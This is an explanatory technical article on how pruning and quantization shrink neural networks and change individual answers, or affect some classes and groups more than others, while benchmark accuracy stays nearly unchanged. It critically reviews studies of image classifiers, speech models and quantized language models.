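# Uneven behavioral damage from pruning and quantization

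## What pruning and quantization change, and what accuracy cannot show

Pruning and quantization are two ways to shrink a trained neural network. Pruning deletes some of the numbers the network learned in training. Quantization keeps all of them but stores each with fewer bits. Engineers use both because large models take up a lot of memory. The 175 billion learned numbers of OpenAI's GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than any single graphics processor could hold when *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) described a way to shrink such models. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize*, a tool for shrinking models to run on ordinary computers, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion learned numbers, at 32.1 gigabytes in its original form and 4.9 gigabytes after rounding to somewhat more than 4 bits each.

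People who compress a model usually check the result by running the original and the compressed copy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and comparing the share each gets right. If the shares match, they treat the copy as a stand-in for the original. But two models can get the same share right while getting different questions right. The copy may do worse on one class of images, or refuse fewer harmful requests, without any change in overall accuracy. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of it is due to chance.

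### Weights, activations and pruning

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, which mostly multiply and add numbers. The learned numbers are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input. The values the network computes from a particular input are its activations. A unit with two inputs computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and x₁ and x₂ are activations from the previous layer. Changing w₁ changes y whenever x₁ is not zero, and the change in y then affects later layers. The full-precision model has the original weights, at 16 or 32 bits each, and pruning or quantizing it produces the compressed copy.

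Pruning sets some weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It assumes that small weights contribute little, which fails when activations differ greatly in size. For example, if a unit has weights w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5 and input activations x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 1, its total output is 5.5. Magnitude pruning deletes w₁, which removes 5.0 of that output.

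Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a pruning method called Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Wanda runs a small sample of text through the model, scores each weight by its magnitude times the typical size of the activation it multiplies, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output. At 50% sparsity, the language model LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. On the much larger LLaMA-65B, Wanda removed half the weights in the pruned layers, which hold about 99% of the model's weights, and average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 66.7%.

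### Rounding weights to a few levels

Some quantization methods round the weights during training so that the network can adapt. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. It is the usual choice for large language models because more training costs too much.

The basic rule is short. A group of weights shares one step size, the distance between neighboring allowed values. With b bits per weight,

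step size = (largest absolute value in the group) ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

To quantize a weight, the computer divides it by the step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores that integer. Multiplying the integer by the step size gives the quantized weight. Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) set out this symmetric rule in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, and *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) lists it as the "restricted range" version. At 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7. Four bits can encode sixteen values, but the rule leaves out −8 to keep the levels symmetric around zero.

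For example, a group might contain the weights 0.03, −0.12, 0.27, 0.49 and 0.70. The largest is 0.70, so the step size is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Weight ÷ step size | Stored integer | Quantized weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.27 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.5 | +0.01 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |

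The rounding error, the quantized value minus the original, never exceeds half a step, which is 0.05 here. Each extra bit roughly halves the step. Rounding has turned the smallest weight into zero, which has the same effect as pruning it. The largest weight sets the step for the whole group, so a single unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

In the example, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3 as long as the step size is unchanged, so that interval is called the rounding cell of the third weight. Further training that moved this weight from 0.27 to 0.34 would not change the compressed copy, but moving it from 0.34 to 0.36 would change the quantized weight by 0.1. Two full-precision models can therefore differ in their weights, and even in their behavior, and still have exactly the same compressed copy if each pair of corresponding weights lies in the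 same cell.

Methods differ in how they round weights to 4 bits. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides the largest value by 8, where the rule above divides by 7. For the same five weights, this gives a step size of 0.0875, which turns 0.27 into 0.2625 and 0.49 into 0.525. Other schemes store a minimum for each group as well as a step size, so the levels need not center on zero. These choices produce compressed copies that differ from one another as well as from the original.

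GPTQ (Frantar et al.), a method common in work on language models, rounds a layer's weight matrix column by column. After each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to keep the layer's output on a small sample of data close to the original. A weight may therefore change before it is rounded, and it can end up at a level that is not the nearest to its original value. The simple picture of the rounding cell holds for plain rounding to the nearest level, but only loosely for GPTQ.

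AWQ protects the weights that are applied to large activations. It multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.27 becomes 0.54, rounds to 0.5 and counts as 0.25 in the result. The largest possible error for that weight falls from 0.05 to 0.025 if the step size stays the same. Lin and colleagues tried this on OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, at 3 bits. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Plain rounding raised it from 10.9 to 23.5. When they doubled 1% of the weight channels before rounding, it rose only to 11.9.

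GGUF is a file format for storing models, according to the ggml project's specification, and not a rounding method. A GGUF file can hold 16-bit weights or weights rounded by many different schemes, which have labels such as Q4_0 and Q4_K_M. As Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, the older schemes give each block of 32 weights its own step size. The newer "K-quants" split blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and often store the groups' step sizes in few bits too. This extra data takes space, and the schemes can mix precisions within a model, so Q4_K_M comes to about 4.9 bits per weight in Llama 3.1 8B, by llama.cpp's own figures.

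All three usually leave the activations at higher precision. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models*, compared the options across 11 model families and found that most models keep their performance on most tasks with 4-bit weights. When they also rounded the activations to 4 bits, most models lost their performance completely.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

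4-bit weights look almost as good as the originals on the usual benchmarks. Kurt averaged five benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got 69.47 at 16 bits and 69.15 for Q4_K_M, whose file is 69% smaller. One 5-bit version scored 69.92, slightly above the original, but Kurt warns that this may be noise.

Accuracy scores each model against the answer key, so it doesn't show whether the original and compressed models get the same questions right. Comparing them requires sorting the questions by whether each model got them right, as Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) do in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. Here is that sorting for an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions on which both models get 700 right.

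| | Compressed copy right | Compressed copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model right | 640 | 60 (losses) | 700 |
| Full-precision model wrong | 60 (gains) | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A flip is an answer that changes between right and wrong, in either direction. With N questions,

accuracy change = (gains − losses) ÷ N

flip rate = (gains + losses) ÷ N

In the table, the accuracy change is (60 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or zero, and the flip rate is (60 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 12%. Together, the two figures determine how many answers the copy lost and how many it gained. If the flip rate were still 12% but accuracy had dropped by two points, the copy would have lost 70 answers and gained 50. Neither figure alone is enough to recover these counts, and accuracy is especially uninformative. Rababah and colleagues show that when both models score 60%, the share of questions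 that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The flip rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to 80%.

A question that both models get wrong is not a flip, even if they choose different wrong options, so the flip rate understates how many answers differ. Rababah and colleagues themselves count such questions as flips when they convert a case where both models were right on 68.2% of questions into a "flip rate" of 31.8%. The same calculation on the table above would give 36%, but the true flip rate is 12%.

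A steady accuracy score is weaker evidence of few flips than it seems. Suppose each of the 120 flips in the table had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The expected change in accuracy would be zero, with a standard deviation of √120, or about 11 questions (1.1 percentage points). So a copy can flip on about an eighth of a benchmark and still usually score within two points of the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports flip rates of up to 13.6% in quantized language models whose accuracy had moved by no more than two points.

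However, the flip rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how the flips are distributed across questions. Suppose 30 of the 60 losses are in one group of 50 questions, such as those on a single medical topic, and the full-precision model got 40 of those 50 right.

| | Questions | Right before | Losses | Gains | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 | 0 | 10 (20%) |
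| All other questions | 950 | 660 (69.5%) | 30 | 60 | 690 (72.6%) |
| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 60 | 60 | 700 (70%) |

Accuracy on the group falls from 80% to 20%. Overall accuracy is still 70% because the compressed copy has improved on the other 950 questions, and the flip rate is still 12%. Someone who relies on the copy for that one topic has a much worse model than they would expect from its overall accuracy.

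How much behavior changes and whether the change is concentrated on some inputs are separate questions. A 12% flip rate may be spread evenly across all inputs, while a 3% flip rate may consist entirely of losses in one small group.

The amount of change caused by compression is best judged against how much two equally legitimate compressed copies of a model differ. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions changed in 8-bit image classifiers that kept their accuracy. Two copies of the same model that differed only in the sample of images used to choose the rounding ranges disagreed with each other about as often. Much of the change therefore seems to depend on arbitrary details of the conversion.

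The test for concentration compares the observed flips with flips scattered at random, and the kind of group matters. Some concentration is unsurprising among items where the model already had little confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) starts from an earlier finding by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit rounding cuts a language model's confidence most on those items. Concentration in a class of images, a topic or a type of harmful request is different, because nobody expects close calls to explain all of it. Small groups also produce false alarms. If the 1,000 questions are divided into twenty groups of 50 and the 60 losses are scattered at random, each group gets three losses on average, but the worst group will usually have six or more. Six losses in a group picked out afterwards as the worst of twenty are therefore about what chance would produce, whereas thirty would be far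 more.

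## Which classes and images pruned image classifiers lose, and why

Much of the early evidence that pruning does uneven damage comes from image classifiers, which assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared networks trained with and without pruning to find the classes and individual images on which the answers changed most. A later revision also covered quantization. The networks are small and old by today's standards, but researchers have since applied the same method to language models. The method exaggerates some of the damage.

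### Thirty pruned networks against thirty unpruned ones

The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a classifier with about 25 million weights. Hooker and colleagues applied magnitude pruning gradually during training, until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights were zero. They trained 30 networks from scratch for each setting and compared the sets. Comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network would show little, because two networks that start from different random weights classify many photographs differently even when trained on the same data.

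Each of these pruned networks was trained from its own random start, rather than compressed from an unpruned network, and could adapt to the missing weights as it learned. The experiment therefore shows what pruned networks lose on average, which may differ from what one particular model loses when its owner compresses it.

To find affected classes, Hooker and colleagues began from the idea that even-handed pruning would lower every class by the same number of points. For each network and each class they computed

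relative class accuracy = class accuracy − overall accuracy

This gives 30 values per class for the unpruned networks and 30 for the pruned ones. A Welch t-test checks whether the two averages differ by more than the spread within each set would explain. A class counts as significantly affected if the p-value is 0.05 or lower, meaning a difference this large would occur by chance at most one time in twenty.

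Suppose pruning lowers overall accuracy by four points. A class that falls from 80% to 76% matches the overall drop, while one that falls from 80% to 65% loses 11 points more. The test can also flag a class that falls from 98% to 97%, because it loses three points less, so a flagged class has not always lost more than average. At high sparsity, many very easy classes will lose less than average simply because they are easy.

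To find the images affected by pruning, Hooker and colleagues took each test image and compared the most common label among the 30 unpruned networks with the most common label among the 30 pruned ones. If the two labels differ, the image is a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE. The comparison doesn't use the correct label, so the majority answer on a PIE may change from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another.

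They also tested three kinds of quantization, all applied after training. One stores the weights as 16-bit numbers, which barely changes them, and the other two store the weights as 8-bit integers. The counts of affected classes differ slightly between the paper's appendix and its main text. The table shows the appendix counts, with the main-text counts in parentheses.

| ImageNet networks | Accuracy (%) | Classes flagged, of 1,000 | PIEs, of 50,000 images |
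|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68 | | |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 (69) | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 (145) | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 (317) | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 (582) | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 (53) | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, "dynamic range" | 76.10 | 144 (121) | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, "fixed-point" | 76.46 | 119 (113) | 2,093 |

Removing half of the weights lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points, but it changes the accuracy of 170 classes relative to the rest. Hooker and colleagues also report that, among the affected classes, those that lose accuracy lose far more on average than the others gain. They conclude that a pruned network "cannibalizes" a few classes to preserve its overall accuracy.

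### How much of this is chance

If 16-bit storage affected no classes, tests at the 0.05 level would still flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, give or take seven if the tests are independent. The 16-bit networks have 58 flagged classes, or 53 by the other count, so there is no sign that 16-bit storage affected any class.

The comparison between 16-bit and unpruned networks produced 2,019 PIEs, more than deleting 30% of the weights did, even though rounding to 16 bits changes hardly any of a network's answers. The count is high because the 16-bit networks almost certainly came from 30 training runs of their own. The paper describes 30 independently trained networks for each compression method. If Hooker and colleagues had instead rounded the 30 unpruned networks, the two sets would have had nearly identical class accuracies, and the t-test would have flagged almost no classes. The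 test flagged the number of classes expected from two separate sets of equally good networks.

The 16-bit row is therefore a control for the rest of the table. Two sets of 30 networks, neither meaningfully compressed, have different majority labels on about 2,000 of the 50,000 test images, or 4%. Training the same network another 30 times would give a PIE count near 2,000.

Against that baseline, 30% pruning has no measurable effect on single images, and its 68 flagged classes are only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. At 50% sparsity there are only 174 more PIEs than in the control, but the 170 flagged classes are well beyond chance. At 70% and 90% both counts are far above the baseline, and the 5,136 PIEs at 90% are two and a half times as many as in the control.

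The evidence still supports the claim that pruning shifts some classes more than others. The stronger claim, that this happens while overall accuracy hardly changes, rests mainly on the class counts at 50% sparsity. The most dramatic figures come from networks at 90% sparsity, which had lost four points of accuracy, a drop visible on the benchmark.

The PIE counts are also too close to rank quantization against 50% pruning. Hooker and colleagues write that all three kinds of quantization produced fewer PIEs than 50% pruning, but one of the 8-bit methods produced the same number, 2,193, and the other two were within 174 of it. The class counts still slightly favor quantization.

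The same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, gives little support for uneven damage across classes. The test flagged one class at 30% and 50% sparsity, none at 70% and two at 90%. Ten tests at this significance level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, uses a stricter rule. It prunes five independently trained networks, each from its own weights, so every pruned network can be compared directly with its original. A class counts as damaged only if the share of its records that the network recognizes falls by at least ten percentage points and by more than twice the normal variation between the five originals. The first condition excludes shifts that are real but too small to matter, and the second guards against chance. Hooker and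 colleagues' test has no minimum size for a shift.

### What the changed images have in common

The unpruned ResNet-50 gets 76.75% of all test images right but only 39.81% of the PIEs from the 90% sparsity comparison. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a PIE. If 29 of 30 unpruned networks agree on an image, pruning has to change many of their answers to change the majority answer, whereas almost anything can flip a 16 to 14 vote, including a fresh set of random starts. PIEs therefore come largely from images with a close vote, where many networks must be wrong.

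The unpruned network's accuracy on PIEs rises with sparsity, from 26% for the PIEs found at 30% sparsity to 29% at 50%, 32% at 70% and 40% at 90%. That pattern fits the baseline of 2,000. Light pruning mostly identifies images whose predicted labels would have changed anyway. Heavy pruning adds images that the unpruned network classified somewhat more accurately, and deleting weights probably harmed performance on those.

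Some images are fragile even without pruning. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often each image was "forgotten" during ordinary training, meaning that the network misclassified it after having classified it correctly. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs, while others were forgotten repeatedly. The counts from separate runs had a correlation of 0.89, so forgetting depends mostly on the image. To check for chance, they replaced the real training updates with shuffled ones, which caused each image to be forgotten at most twice. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, those images were forgotten most often.

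To find out what was unusual about the PIEs, Hooker and colleagues showed 85 volunteers 1,230 ImageNet photographs, a balanced mix of PIEs and other images, without telling them which were which. The clearest difference was that 44% of PIEs required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. 59% of PIEs contained several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Blur, odd framing and similar defects were no more common among PIEs (13.7%) than among the other images (14.4%), although the paper lists corrupted images among the things that set PIEs apart.

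The figure for wrong or inadequate labels is less reliable. The revised paper gives 44% for PIEs and 9% for other images, the same pair it gives for fine distinctions, which looks like a copying mistake. An earlier version gives 22% and 12%. By either figure, many PIEs have an official label that is only one of several reasonable answers. If a picture shows both a paddle and a canoe, a network that switches from one label to the other has not clearly become worse, even if the switch lowers its benchmark accuracy.

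Noise is a clearer case of harm because it doesn't change the correct answer. Hooker and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a version of the test images with artificial defects. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy by four percentage points on clean images and five on brightened ones. On images with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, accuracy fell by 17 points, from 42.2% to 25.3%. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%. Hooker and colleagues report this as a 60% relative drop, but the difference is only about 40 photographs.

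The most socially significant result comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Networks trained to decide whether a person is blond had an accuracy of 94.7% without pruning and 94.1% at 90% sparsity. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), a follow-up led by Hooker, reports that attributes rare in the training data are over-represented among the images whose majority label changes. Men and people who are not young are among the rarer groups in CelebA. *Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a visual tool for inspecting compressed models, repeated the blond-hair setup and also found many images that the original and compressed networks classify differently.

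The published CelebA counts, however, are inconsistent with the error rates. Hooker and colleagues list 3,229 PIEs at 90% sparsity, or 16.17% of the test images, which implies a test set of about 20,000. At 99% sparsity they list 8,754 PIEs, or 44%. The task has only two possible answers, so on every PIE the majority of either the pruned or the unpruned networks must be wrong. A majority can only be wrong if at least half of the 30 networks are wrong, so the share of images with a wrong majority is at most twice the average error rate. The average error was 5.27% without pruning and 9.02% at 99% sparsity, so PIEs can make up at most 2 × (5.27% + 9.02%), or about 29%, of the images. The counts must come from a different set of images or a different rule. Rare groups may still suffer more, but the CelebA counts are poor evidence of how much.

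### A bound on what each group can lose

Hooker and colleagues left open why certain classes suffer. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, proposed a cause. Their argument concerns the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so it is zero when the network is certain and right. For a group of examples a, such as one class or one demographic group, the extra loss is

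R(a) = average loss on group a after pruning − average loss on group a before pruning

A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Pruning sets some of them to zero, which moves the point by a vector Δ. The length d of Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights. For example, deleting the two weights 0.06 and 0.08 gives d = √(0.0036 + 0.0064) = 0.1.

Two properties of the group determine how its loss responds to a small move. The gradient g is the list of slopes of the group's loss, one for each weight, and its length ‖g‖ is the slope in the steepest direction. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A standard approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion, gives

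R(a) = g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + terms of order d³

The first term is largest when the move points straight up the slope, so it can't exceed ‖g‖ × d. The second is largest when the move follows the most curved direction, so it can't exceed ½ × λ × d². Together,

R(a) ≤ ‖g‖ d + ½ λ d² + terms of order d³

All groups share the same network, so d is the same for all of them. Any difference in the bound comes from the gradient and the curvature. Take a move of length 0.1 and two groups. Group A has a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, and group B has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 60. Without the higher-order terms, the limits are

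Group A: 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06

Group B: 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 60 × 0.1² = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40

If the loss rises by the full 0.06, the probability of the correct answer typically falls by about 6%. If it rises by 0.40, the probability falls by a third.

Tran and colleagues connect both quantities to how sure the network is. Consider a classifier with two answers, which computes a raw score z for each example and converts it to a probability p. The correct answer y is 1 or 0. The curvature of the group's loss then satisfies

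λ ≤ group average of [ p(1 − p) × ‖∇z‖² + |p − y| × λ(∇²z) ]

Here ∇z is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and λ(∇²z) is the largest curvature of the score. Tran and colleagues use one symbol for the score and the probability, but both terms must be computed from the score. The factor p(1 − p) measures closeness to the decision boundary, where both answers are equally likely. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an example at the boundary can contribute about 25 times as much curvature as one at p = 0.99. The factor |p − y| is the size of the error. The gradient's size is similarly bounded by the group average of |p − y| × ‖∇z‖, so it can be large only for groups on which the network makes large errors or its score is very sensitive to the weights.

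A plausible reason that pruning hurts the groups that are already difficult for a network is that their examples lie near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the prediction. The size of a model's margin also predicts which of a language model's individual answers will flip.

### What happened on UTKFace, and what the bound leaves out

Tran and colleagues tested the idea on UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to predict one of five ethnic categories, removed increasing shares of its weights, smallest first, and averaged the results of ten runs. The network began with high accuracy on the White category, which made up 42% of the photographs, and heavy pruning left that accuracy unchanged or raised it. The Others category, which made up 7%, began with lower accuracy and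 a larger gradient, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Groups with higher curvature were also closer to the decision boundary and had lower accuracy. A larger classifier, VGG-19, showed the same pattern.

The groups in this experiment are also the classes the network has to predict. "Others" is a catch-all class whose members may have little in common, so it might be hard to learn for reasons unrelated to how many photographs it has.

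The bound gives only the maximum possible damage. In the example, the gradient term for group B can be anything from −0.10 to +0.10, depending on whether the move goes up or down the slope. If the move runs sideways across B's slope and along a flat direction, B loses almost nothing, while A may lose its full 0.06. The limit for every group rises with the share of weights deleted, but accuracy on photographs of White people went up in the experiment. Tran and colleagues' argument works only if the move comes about equally close to the worst case for every group, which the derivation doesn't guarantee.

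The approximation is also most accurate when the weights move only a short distance. Deleting 90% of the weights may be a large enough change for the terms of order d³ to outweigh the others. The bound does not cover the further training that pruned networks usually get.

Tran and colleagues also state that a larger group's gradient is never longer than a smaller group's, which would explain why pruning hurts minorities. Their proof assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the total loss is zero. For a larger group of size n₁ and a smaller one of size n₂, this means n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ = 0, where g₁ and g₂ are the groups' gradients. The two gradients then point in opposite directions, and the smaller group's is n₁/n₂ times as long. With groups of 80 and 20, it would be four times as long.

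The proof fails with three groups. If groups of 50, 30 and 20 examples have gradients of 0.6, −1 and 0 along some direction, the total is 50 × 0.6 − 30 × 1 + 20 × 0 = 0, as it should be at a minimum. But the smallest group has no gradient, and the largest has one of 0.6. UTKFace has five ethnic categories, so the proof doesn't apply to the main experiment.

The evidence for the size claim is therefore experimental. Larger groups did have smaller gradients across the five categories. Tran and colleagues also repeated one group's photographs up to 20 times in the training data, and that group's gradient fell below those of the others. This shows that a group's weight in training matters, but not that size matters more than difficulty in a natural dataset.

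### A remedy that did not carry over to new images

If unequal gradients and curvatures cause the unequal damage, making them equal should reduce it. Tran and colleagues recommend a shortcut, which is to require that each group's loss equal the overall loss. Computing gradients and curvatures for every group at every training step takes more than ten times as long. With the shortcut, training adds a penalty for each group whose loss differs from the overall loss and increases the penalty for as long as the difference lasts.

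In one test, a small network predicted ethnicity from UTKFace photographs, and the groups were age bands. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. The table compares ordinary pruning with a version in which Tran and colleagues applied the remedy to the pruned network.

| Share of weights deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no remedy (%) | 54.6 | 54.5 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
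| Accuracy, remedy (%) | 53.8 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| Gap, no remedy (points) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Gap, remedy (points) | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

The remedy cut the gap from 13.4 to 5 points at 90% sparsity, but overall accuracy fell by almost nine points. It barely changed the gap at 30% sparsity and widened it slightly at 70%. Without any remedy, the gap was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 30%, the opposite of what the paper's main argument suggests. On the larger networks ResNet-50 and VGG-19, Tran and colleagues report smaller gaps with the remedy at similar accuracy.

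Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, objected that this remedy has the wrong target. Equal losses ignore how the unpruned network treated each group, so a group that was behind before pruning counts the same as one that pruning pushed behind. They propose to limit, for each group,

excess accuracy gap = (group's accuracy loss) − (overall accuracy loss)

Hooker and colleagues' relative class accuracy can also be used as a constraint during training. With a tolerance of one point, no group may lose more than one point of accuracy beyond the overall loss. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, the category Others lost about ten points more accuracy on the training images than the model lost overall after ordinary retraining. The constraint reduced the differences between groups more than Tran and colleagues' remedy did.

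Hashemizadeh and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested, including their own, reduced the unequal damage on images the networks had not seen in training. They believe they were the first to document this. A network's owner cares about new images, so none of these methods was a working remedy.

### Later tests on speech and text

People now compress language and speech models more often than ResNets, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) tested speech recognition models with whole layers removed, a coarser operation than deleting single weights. On one dataset, Fair-Speech, the gap between demographic groups widened without showing in the overall score. This did not happen consistently on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings.

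On the English recordings, Whisper large originally got 11.1% of words wrong for speakers with US accents and 15.8% for speakers with Indian and South Asian accents. After the deepest pruning, which removed eight layers, the rates were 17.8% and 24.8%. The gap grew from 4.7 to 7 points, but the ratio between the two rates stayed at about 1.4. The overall error rate rose from 12.1% to 13% at the first pruning step and reached 19.1% at the last, so the damage was noticeable in the overall rate from the start. Pruning did not shrink an existing gap in any of the datasets.

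In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the majority-vote method on text with two language models, BERT and BiLSTM. BERT is a transformer (the design behind today's chatbots), and BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions. They tested eight pruning methods at five sparsity levels on four datasets, again training 30 networks per setting, for 9,840 training runs in all.

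In the SNLI dataset, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Given a sentence about a woman painting a mural, the unpruned model correctly judged that "There is a woman painting" follows, but the pruned model called it a contradiction. The table shows the share of SNLI items that were PIEs for the pruning method that preserved accuracy best overall.

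| Share of weights deleted | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% | 28% |
| BiLSTM | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 23% |

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that the share of PIEs grows with pruning and that BERT is more sensitive than BiLSTM. The share clearly grows for BERT, but for BiLSTM it stays at 5 to 6% from 20% to 90% sparsity, close to the 4% of examples on which two sets of unpruned ResNets disagree. The paper's main analysis doesn't compare two unpruned sets, so it can't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of training another 30 networks. That comparison would have needed little compute next to the other 9,840 runs.

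The largest figures in the study probably come instead from networks that have collapsed and give the same answer to every input. For several methods at high sparsity, the PIE share for BERT is exactly 50% on a two-way task and 66% on SNLI, which has three answers, as one would expect from such a network.

They also report that pruning lowers accuracy much more on PIEs than on the data as a whole. This is close to automatic, because PIEs are the items on which pruning changed the majority answer, so most of the change in accuracy has to come from them.

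Tropeano and colleagues found that, on the two datasets of documents with many possible topics, PIEs appeared in both common and rare topics and roughly followed the distribution of all documents, except for the most frequent topics. That counts against the view that pruning mainly hurts rare classes. PIEs were also common among the training items with the largest errors early on. In BERT, 80 to 100% of the items in the top group were PIEs. Tropeano and colleagues call these items the most influential for what the model learns. But their score is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer during training, so it also measures difficulty, and close votes are most likely on difficult items.

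The text of PIEs differs too little from other text for a reader to pick them out. For BERT on SNLI, averaged over the pruning methods, it was at most 3% harder to read by standard readability formulas and 2% longer, and it contained up to 6% more difficult words. Tropeano and colleagues did not test models that generate text, because 30 training runs per setting would have taken too many resources for the largest of them.

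## Why language models change answers while accuracy stays level

Studying quantization doesn't require the repeated training runs that kept Tropeano and colleagues from testing models that generate text. Researchers can round the weights of one trained model and compare the copy's answers with the original's, question by question, so differences between training runs don't affect the results. Dutta and colleagues gave the first full account of such comparisons. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and 01.AI's Yi, and scored the copies on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within one point of the original. The 8-bit version of GPTQ never flipped more than 1.5% of the answers, but the other five schemes typically flipped between 2% and 10%.

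The 13.6% flip rate mentioned earlier comes from Llama2-7b chat, quantized to 8 bits with SmoothQuant. That version lost 2.36 points on MMLU, slightly more than the summary's two-point limit. A clearer example is the 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama2-13b chat, whose MMLU accuracy fell by 0.14 points while 6.49% of its answers flipped.

Flips were more common when the model had to write out a solution. On GSM8K, which consists of math word problems, the original Llama2-70b chat got 43.3% right and a 4-bit copy got 44.2%, but 18.3% of the answers flipped. One different word early in a solution can change the rest of it. On TriviaQA, where each answer is a short fact, flips stayed below 5%.

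### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It is surprising that gains and losses balance. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right and compression changes 10% of its answers at random. About 60 right answers would become wrong, but only about 13 of the 40 changed wrong answers would become right, so accuracy would fall by almost five points.

Dutta and colleagues explain why accuracy stays level using the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding changes the probabilities slightly, which can swap two options only if they were already close. Wrong answers have smaller margins than right ones, so they change more often. The table shows this for 4-bit GPTQ copies on MMLU.

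| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Average margin, right / wrong answers | Share that changed, right / wrong answers (%) | Accuracy change (points) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b chat | 47.2 | 0.715 / 0.493 | 9.3 / 15.3 | −0.58 | 8.26 |
| Llama2-13b chat | 53.5 | 0.720 / 0.435 | 6.1 / 14.4 | −0.14 | 6.49 |
| Llama2-70b chat | 63.2 | 0.758 / 0.434 | 3.7 / 9.5 | −0.45 | 4.26 |
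| Yi-6b chat | 63.0 | 0.720 / 0.363 | 8.6 / 20.7 | −1.53 | 9.36 |
| Yi-34b chat | 74.9 | 0.824 / 0.469 | 5.8 / 18.4 | −1.71 | 7.05 |

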